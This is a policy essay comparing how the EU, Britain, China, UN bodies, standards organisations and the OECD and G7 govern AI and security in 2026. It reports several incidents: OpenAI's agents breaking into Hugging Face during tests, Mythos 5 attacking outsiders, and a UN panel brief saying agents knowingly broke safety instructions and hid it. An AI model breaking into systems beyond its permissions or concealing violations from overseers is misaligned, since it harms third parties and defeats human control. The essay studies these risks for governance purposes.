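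The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires every maker to document its model. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The $10^{25}$ threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based.

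Article 2(3) excludes national security from the EU AI Act. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not regulate it the way it regulates product safety. The article also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when the user is a private contractor. If an army lends its image-recognition system to the police, the Act covers the police's use of it.

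Governments therefore have a reason to describe a use of AI as national security when it is closer to policing. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2020, when it ruled in cases about phone and internet records that invoking national security does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. But those cases concerned duties on private telecoms companies, and the AI Act explicitly exempts private contractors, which may leave the court less room to rule the same way on AI.

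*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
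| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without consent, and marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale in August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties on older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

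The legislators said the rules for high-risk systems were delayed because technical standards and national supervisors were not in place on time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### What the AI Office can demand

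The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. If it is worried about a model that finds software flaws, for example, officials can demand the maker's documentation and any other information they need to check compliance, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. They must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the company risks a fine if its answers are wrong or incomplete.

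If the documents are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, and lets officials ask for the weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access the company's own employees have. They can also make the company stop logging what the testers do. This is sensible, because a company that could read the test questions might train its next model on them.

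The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover. In September 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If officials find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, they can keep a model off the market before they open formal proceedings. Before fining a company, the Commission sends it the preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. The company can also challenge the decision in court. The US testing framework of June 2026 offers companies much less protection, though the AI Act gives European companies no way to have a general-purpose model approved before release.

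The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the tests in which their models had broken into outside systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

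By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to people cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing their replies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Stanciuc's sources argue that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is probably strongest for models that Europeans could already use, because their makers had a continuing duty to assess and reduce the risks. If the argument fails, the Office will have little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

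Staffing also limits enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that received these powers had 36 people. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The omnibus promises the Office adequate resources but guarantees no money, because funding is subject to the normal budget procedure.

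The omnibus also made the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its staff can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, and the Office can impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. National authorities still supervise AI in critical infrastructure and the systems that police and border forces themselves provide. The Commission has therefore gained power over consumer AI at the expense of member states, as Mügge expected, but much less over the uses closest to national security.

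### Have rights lost out to security in the EU?

The EU has so far added security to its rules on rights without replacing them. The two newest bans protect people's dignity and children's safety and do not concern rival states. The Commission is also consulting on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2027. Even the first requests under the new powers covered copyright as well as cybersecurity.

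The order in which the rules take effect favours security. Officials can already examine a model's hacking capabilities, but most of the protections for job applicants against faulty hiring systems will not apply until December 2027, 16 months later than the original Act provided. The omnibus also reduced what companies must register when they judge that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, and it softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI. Legislators justified these changes mainly by citing the cost to businesses and the need to support innovation. Concern about competitiveness has probably weakened the rights-based rules more than concern about security has.

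Civil rules may also affect the armed forces that Article 2(3) exempts. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* describes three ways this could happen. Regulation can change which products companies develop, and so what armies can buy. Judges who interpret civil rules can set expectations that later limit military uses. Compliance can also make products sold to both civilian and military customers more expensive or riskier to develop.

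The first and third of these are convincing, because armed forces increasingly buy commercial models. A company that has to redesign a model for European hospitals is unlikely to keep a separate version for one small army. The effect need not be harmful, since an army that buys a model with well-documented weaknesses is better off than one that discovers them during an operation. The paper stresses the negative side because it is meant to persuade defence officials to take part in civil debates. The argument about judges is more speculative, since a court that reads Article 2(3) literally would have no reason to apply the Act to a purely military system. The paper describes potential effects and does not measure how often they occur.

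### Britain's testing institute

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. Its AI policy moved closer to cybersecurity after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a release some officials called a "Sputnik moment". In a post for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Lilly Pijnenburg Muller describes how policymakers hurried to fit AI into existing security frameworks, and how their meetings with Silicon Valley companies reinforced this.

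The British government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It was supposed to study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Fifteen months later, in a speech in Munich, Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its priorities became chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to eWeek. It was also to work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends British networks.

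Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" was fair for tests of dangerous capabilities, which the institute already ran, but not for its work on bias. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa also found that the institute's public material had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes. The institute still studies safety failures, such as in its 2026 research on why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, so Rachovitsa goes too far in concluding that it now focuses only on security risks.

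Britain's AISI has a little under $90 million a year and more than three times the staff of CAISI, its US counterpart, according to Transformer. Both bodies test unreleased models only with the companies' agreement, but developers have publicly credited AISI with more findings.

Much of the influence of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from testing companies' models. A company that lets AISI test a model learns about weaknesses before criminals find them, at little cost. The institute's staff learn how the newest models behave, so ministers and other agencies turn to them for advice, which makes AISI more useful to the next company. Personal links also help. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. Seven other countries had set up similar institutes by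 the time Rachovitsa wrote.

AISI's influence depends on companies' goodwill, because they can withdraw access and it cannot make them repair a weakness or delay a release. Soon after taking office in 2024, Kyle told technology companies that a planned AI bill would turn the institute into a public body at arm's length from ministers, but in mid-2026 it still lacked regulatory powers. Its reputation therefore matters more than a regulator's would, which made the July incident, in which its own tests reached real people, a greater threat to it.

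### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* is used for both road safety (*jiaotong anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). An official who checks a model's *anquan* can therefore use the same test to look for inaccurate medical advice and for calls to overthrow the government.

Chinese regulators use one document to cover AI risks that European officials would divide among several laws. China's main technical requirements for generative AI, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers threats to the political system and "core socialist values". The others cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and answers that are too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

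China has regulated AI one application at a time. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* describes rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023, which require a security assessment before some services open to the public. A company that wants to launch a chatbot has three main duties:

- **Filing.** It gives the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) details of the service, its training data and its own security assessment. In practice this works like a licence, because a chatbot that could influence public opinion may not open to the public without it.
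- **Testing.** Under the 2024 requirements, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.
- **Labelling.** Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file data. Online platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users.

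The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing the test with a model that avoids every question about Chinese history or politics. Regulators want a chatbot that answers such questions in an acceptable way.

The CAC leads this system. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy, so it combines regulation with political control of information. The industry ministry supervises telecoms and promotes the AI industry, while the public security ministry runs the police and investigates cybercrime. The two ministries, the CAC and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued the labelling rules. The standards committee cannot punish anyone, but its tests determine what a company must show when it files. A revised version of its requirements took effect as a national standard in November 2025.

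Chinese lawmakers added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law when they amended it in October 2025. The amendments, in force since January 2026, commit the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen ethics rules, risk assessment and security supervision. The article imposes no detailed duties on developers, but it gives regulators a basis in national law for further rules. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures from one million yuan to ten million (about $1.4 million).

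These duties look technology-centred because they consist of tests, labels and documents, but their purpose is closer to security, since they protect political stability as well as users. New figures from *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* reflect both aspects. *Anquan* has more links to other terms than any other word in the Chinese texts, but the most influential terms concern generated content, labels and service providers. The rules deal mainly with AI output that reaches the public. The 2023 measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory that shares a model only with a few security firms might not need to file it. The draft export controls of October 2026 address dangerous capabilities more directly, but only when technology leaves the country.

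### Three authorities compared

| Source of influence | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAC and its partner agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and information | Can demand documents, weights and staff-level access, though research may be exempt | Early access to leading US models, if companies agree | Receive filings and test results before public launch |
| Power to impose penalties | Fines of up to 3% of turnover and removal from the market | None | Can order changes, suspend services and impose fines |
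| Expertise and money | 36 staff in July 2026, plus outside experts | Strong technical team with a little under $90 million a year | Large bureaucracies and specialist standards committees, but companies do much of the testing |
| Acceptance by states | Binding on member states, many of them slow to appoint authorities | Other countries have copied it, but it had no say over the US shutdown | Strong at home, with little formal authority abroad |

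The EU had clear authority over its internal market but not over national security, so it addressed dangerous capabilities through a product law that requires companies to assess systemic risks. Britain's AI Safety Institute took on security work through its model testers and their links with cyber and intelligence agencies, before it was renamed the AI Security Institute. China's leaders treated online information as a matter of political security before generative AI existed, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could extend its controls to chatbots.

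These origins affect what each authority would notice about a model that finds software flaws. AISI would probably learn the most, because its staff might test the model's hacking skills before release. However, they could only advise the company to wait. The AI Office could keep the model off the European market if its small staff recognised the danger in time. The Chinese question banks would show whether a public version gave subversive or discriminatory answers, but they would not measure whether it could break into computer systems.

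## Can the United Nations and the standards bodies set the rules?

The European, British and Chinese authorities have power mainly within their own borders, but a model that finds software flaws can do damage in any country. Organisations open to almost every state could in principle write rules for all those states. Several are trying, but none can make a company hand over a model for inspection.

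| Body | Members | What it can decide on AI | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Nothing binding | A preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on AI agents in September |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with other participants | Nothing binding | First meeting in July 2026 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states | Binding protocols, if no party objects | Two years of drafting on autonomous weapons, from 2027 |
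| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 states, plus companies | Voluntary standards | First resolution of its standards assembly on AI, in 2024 |
| ISO and IEC, the main general standards organisations | National standards bodies | Voluntary standards | A widely used standard for managing AI, in 2023 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | Unclear until it starts work | China's ratification in November 2026 |

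### The UN's scientific panel

In 2024 an advisory group to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Member states accepted both proposals that September, and the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, according to Fudan University. The resolution passed without a vote, probably because it gave them such limited roles. Both cover only non-military uses of AI, and the panel's task is to summarise existing research each year in a way that informs policy without prescribing it.

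The disagreement became clear in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. America's European allies and China voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two American academics sit on the panel anyway, since members serve in a personal capacity.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which include the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Security and the environment share a single domain. The report's main warning to governments is that by the time the evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

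The panel's next publication dealt much more directly with security. On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, it released a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The brief treats poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but its greater concern is that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

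The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the principle behind the UN Security Council that a threat to one state concerns all of them. This comes close to macrosecuritisation, the attempt to present a danger as a threat to humanity, but without the demand for exceptional measures. The panel looks instead to aviation and medicine, where people learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, outside scrutiny and several layers of safeguards.

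One of the AI panel's strengths is speed: it published its brief about two months after the break-in. The UN's climate panel takes a long time to publish its summaries because governments approve them line by line, though this makes the text hard to disown later. The AI panel's weakness is its limited access to evidence. It summarises existing research, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators choose to publish. It has no right to ask for the agents' records that METR's investigators read inside OpenAI.

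Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and decline if they lose either. Governments ignore scientists who do not understand their circumstances, but have little use for a report that politicians have shaped. The American vote against the panel makes its work harder, since most of the companies it needs to learn from are American.

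Others think the panel has already tried too hard to be neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares official definitions of AI since 2019 and finds that mention of the people who design the systems gradually disappears. He worries that laws based on the panel's definition will repeat this omission. The trend in wording is real, but its effect on the law is probably small. The EU's AI Act, one of the texts he criticises, still puts most of its duties on the companies that provide AI systems.

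### The Global Dialogue and the Security Council

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel presented its report there. Every member state has a seat, and companies, researchers and campaigners can also take part. According to a UN notice (2026), the secretary-general's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office run the dialogue together, and the next session is in New York in May 2027. The resolution asks the chairs for a summary of the discussion, so even a successful session would produce no rules. Digital Watch describes UN work on AI in general as a way to coordinate and develop shared principles.

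Guterres had told governments a few days earlier that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have in the outcome (UN, 2026). Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, told UN News (2026) that the UN is the body that could deal with the technology, but asked, "will its Member States move?"

The Security Council could set AI rules that bind every member state, and it is the only UN body with that power. It debated AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025, but none of these debates produced a resolution. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto, so the two leading AI powers would both have to accept any binding measure. At the 2025 debate Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

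A newer UN forum, the Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies, may matter more for a model that finds software flaws. The forum is permanent and covers how states should behave in cyberspace. It held its organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in July. If a government used the model to break into another country's power grid, diplomats could raise the matter there, citing existing international law and voluntary norms, including one against attacks on critical infrastructure. The forum has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

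### Why the weapons talks need consensus

Since neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI, states have discussed it mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention dates from 1980 and is a short framework with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so a single objection can stop one. Each state then decides whether to join the protocol.

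The convention works by consensus because a rule about a weapon achieves little unless the states that own the weapon accept it. Military powers would probably not have joined if a majority of states without such weapons could vote to ban them. Consensus worked in 1995, when the parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. But no major power considered those lasers essential, whereas several now expect to depend on autonomous weapons.

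The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The delegates did not decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the experts are to recommend one or the other once they have a text.

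Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules.

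The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though Jurist describes some of them as only open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, and a two-thirds majority would have required only 86. The voting rule therefore decided the result, and because it will apply again in 2028, Washington or Moscow could block a binding protocol then too.

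The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts must produce rules by a deadline for the first time, but two years is a long time to wait for rules on weapons that armies already use in Ukraine and elsewhere.

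Much military AI will remain outside the rules even if the experts succeed. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. AI that searches drone footage isn't covered if an analyst approves each strike, even if she approves a list of targets in seconds. A model that breaks into an enemy's networks may not be covered either.

Some observers want to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A willing majority could then write strong rules without waiting for Russia to agree, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have also recently left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way, probably the ones most likely to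 have to fight.

### Resolutions and summits on military AI

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block it, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. In 2024 it adopted two on civilian AI without a vote. The United States proposed the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China proposed the second, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each supported the other's text, which now looks like a high point in their cooperation at the UN.

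The United States, which has the most advanced AI, has reversed its position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. In December 2023 it voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on them, which passed by 152 votes to 4. In November 2025 it joined Russia and three other states in voting against a similar text in the Assembly's disarmament committee, while support from other states held steady, with 156 voting in favour.

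Governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul a year later, 61 accepted a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a list of principles on matters such as human responsibility and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and the United States and China did not.

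The summit texts are not binding, so the falling number of signatures is a bad sign. The decline may partly reflect the content, since governments sign general statements more readily than specific ones. But the summits were meant to make agreement easier by letting states settle on good practice without a treaty. If the largest military powers won't make a voluntary promise, they are unlikely to accept a binding one in Geneva.

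### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Standards bodies attract less attention than arms talks but often have more effect on products. A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something. It is voluntary at first and becomes binding when a customer, a trade agreement or a law refers to it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. ISO and IEC wrote it through their joint committee on AI, created in 2017. The committee takes up a topic if a national standards body proposes it, enough members vote for it and several promise to send experts. The experts write drafts and answer comments, and then the national bodies vote, with one vote per country. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's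 participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard for AI management first gained real force through procurement. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. If a hospital group then requires this certificate from every AI supplier, the standard becomes compulsory for any company that wants to bid, even though no legislature has passed it.

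The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that ignores a standard may have to defend its own rule against a complaint from another member. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to an X-ray machine with built-in AI but perhaps not to a chatbot on a foreign server.

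Regulation is the third route, and ISO/IEC 42001 has been less successful there. An international vote does not settle what European law will require. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company that doesn't follow it must prove compliance in some other way, which most companies would rather avoid. European standards bodies could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's rules on quality management, but they set out to write a separate standard. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights.

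Security concerns weaken all three routes. The trade agreement lists national security among the legitimate reasons for a government to regulate, so a state can cite it to defend blocking a foreign model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a procedure for assessing risks, but not whether its newest model can break into a bank's computer systems. Anthropic's certificate made no visible difference when the US Commerce Department stopped access to the company's models in June 2026.

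### The ITU, ISO and the Chinese share

The ITU is a UN agency, and its 194 member states each have one vote. Companies can also join, and their engineers do much of the drafting. Most ITU standards pass by consensus after a comment period, but states elect the organisation's leaders and decide at large conferences what it works on. In 2024 its standards assembly adopted its first resolution on AI.

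The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, which in theory makes the two organisations less political than the ITU. The difference depends on the country, since the American and British members are private organisations while China's is a government agency. The more practical difference is which countries have the resources to take part. An African telecoms ministry already has a delegation at the ITU, which also offers training, but its country may have no experts to send to a dozen ISO working groups. Developing states therefore tend to have more influence at the ITU. Many American companies prefer industry forums in which governments have no votes.

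Giving each state one vote doesn't automatically favour America's rivals. In the 2022 election to replace Houlin Zhao of China as the ITU's secretary-general, the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian by 139 votes to 25.

China's share of contributions to ITU standardisation is weak evidence of its influence, because a contribution is any document that a member submits to a working group, from a complete draft standard to a comment on one paragraph. If a Chinese company submits 60 papers and a Korean company 40, the Chinese share is 60%, even if the group bases its standard on a single Korean draft. People who worry about Chinese influence often claim that China supplies more than half of all contributions, but that figure goes back to a 2022 report and does not show the position at the end of 2026.

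China's share of contributions also depends on who else takes part. If American companies take their work to industry forums, China's share at the ITU rises even if Chinese engineers write no more than before. A better test would look at how much Chinese text survives into finished standards, who edits those standards, and whether companies outside China build products that follow them. A high share does show that Chinese companies make a great effort at the ITU, but not that they control the results. The effort can still help them later, because the people who write most of the drafts also decide what everyone else discusses.

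### China's new organisation

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian states. Neither the United States nor any EU member was among these first signatories.

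According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), WAICO's council will make decisions and its secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The council can admit observers and set up working groups. The agreement's stated aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI, a goal almost any government could support.

Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that membership had reached 38 by mid-August. China ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to do so and that work to set up the organisation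 was continuing, Xinhua reported. The number of founding members was still 38, and WAICO has not yet written a rule or a standard.

WAICO's relationship with the UN is ambiguous. Its agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Yet China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. China can support both organizations, but it is one of 193 members at the UN and the founder, host and by far the strongest AI power in WAICO.

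China's offer is mostly practical. President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and China's draft export controls include extra help for WAICO members. For a government with few AI engineers and no chip industry, this is more useful than a seat at a two-day conference. Accepting it may weaken that government's position with Washington, which, according to Stanciuc, was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps.

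WAICO is unlikely to become a strict security regulator. In a position paper for the UN's cyber forum in July, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. China would find it awkward to hold that position and also inspect other countries' laboratories. The organisation could still affect security indirectly, because a country that trains its officials in Shanghai and builds its public services on Chinese models will worry less about American restrictions and more about Chinese ones.

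### Are universal bodies gaining influence?

The case for letting the United Nations and the standards bodies set the rules begins with legitimacy. Fudan University repeats a UN figure that 118 countries have taken part in no influential international process on AI governance. This somewhat overstates their exclusion, because the UN's advisers looked only at seven initiatives outside the UN, and every UNESCO member had already adopted that agency's recommendation on AI ethics. Still, most governments had no part in the decisions that affect them most, such as the Fable 5 shutdown. Only a body open to every state can claim to represent these countries.

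China and the United States also want other countries' votes. China founded an organisation to win their support, and Washington drafted a letter on the matter. Both need these countries as customers for their models and would like them to adopt compatible standards. The UN cannot impose national laws, but it can influence them because legislators borrow its language. Definitions of AI have already passed from the OECD to the EU and then to the UN panel. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If national laws on incident reporting adopt that definition, it will affect what companies must disclose.

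The case against relying on the UN is that none of its bodies can test an unreleased model, read an agent's records or fine a company. The panel and the dialogue also exclude military AI. The states that could provide access to models and records are increasingly unwilling to sign even voluntary texts. A majority of 156 votes at the UN adds legitimacy, but it does not give anyone access to an AI laboratory's servers.

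The second argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities. The first is fairly convincing for ordinary products, where a standard can spread through contracts without inspectors. Security-centred governance therefore reduces the influence of universal bodies, although it gives them more to discuss.

Nuclear history suggests how this could change. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors because the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted to stop other countries from building the bomb. The United States and China share a similar interest in keeping hacking and biological weapons skills away from criminals and terrorists. If they agreed on how to check models for such skills, a UN agency could do the checking, and its universal membership would make the inspections easier for other states to accept. But the two powers would have to agree first. Models would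 also be harder to monitor than nuclear material, which inspectors can count and seal in a room, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can duplicate them in minutes.

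## What influence do alliances and smaller groups of states have?

If the United States and China ever agree on how to check AI models, they will probably settle the terms between themselves before taking them to the UN. Small groups of states can often agree when all 193 UN members can't, because fewer governments have to accept the wording and they usually start with similar aims. In the Brookings Institution essay *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect economic and security allies to cooperate most deeply on AI, and wider groups to find only narrow common ground.

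Small groups also keep secrets better. Suppose five governments receive a warning about an unrepaired flaw in banking software, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, whatever the others do. The chance that the warning gets out is

$$1-0.99^{5}\approx 5\%.$$

If all 193 UN members receive a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.99^{193}$, or about 86%. Some governments are more likely to leak than others, but each additional recipient increases the risk.

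Small groups of states have less legitimacy with the governments they leave out. Banks in Nigeria may run the same software as banks in member countries, but Nigeria's government learns of a flaw later and has no say in when. A rule written by seven rich countries may be good, but other governments never agreed to it and can reasonably suspect that it favours the countries that wrote it.

### How OECD wording became law

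The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The principles are that AI should benefit people, respect human rights, be transparent and work safely, and that somebody should be accountable for it. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely switch off a system that risks undue harm.

The OECD's AI principles are not binding, but other bodies have copied them widely. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, which brought in China and India, which are not OECD members. A 2020 US law defines AI in nearly the same words the OECD had used a year earlier. The OECD updated its definition in November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, and the negotiators adopted most of the new wording. The Council of Europe did the same in its AI treaty.

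This happens partly because officials who negotiate at the OECD often advise on laws at home, and a definition that dozens of governments have already accepted saves them months of argument. Companies that sell in many countries also prefer a single definition. Turobov and colleagues report that the OECD's work on accountability and transparency now influences policy in more than 70 countries.

This influence can be very limited, though. A shared definition determines which systems a law covers, but not what their makers must do. The American law of 2020 mainly organised research, while the AI Act can lead to large fines. The definition also doesn't help decide which models are dangerous, since a spam filter and a model that breaks into networks both count as AI systems.

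### What the G7 asks of companies

Japan started the Hiroshima AI process in 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies. By October the group had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test models before and after release, share information about incidents, protect model weights and help people recognise AI-generated content.

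Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer seven sets of questions, for example on how they identify risks and who inside the company is responsible for them, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Neither the G7 nor the OECD checks whether companies' answers are true. The reports can still have legal consequences, because consumer law in many countries forbids companies to mislead the public. If a company reported that it isolates its agents during tests, and the agents then attacked somebody else's servers, an American state attorney general could quote the report in court. The framework may therefore be more useful to American states than to the G7.

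The G7 has less effect on what its own members do. Its leaders did not discuss the American order against Anthropic's models when they met at Evian in June 2026.

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

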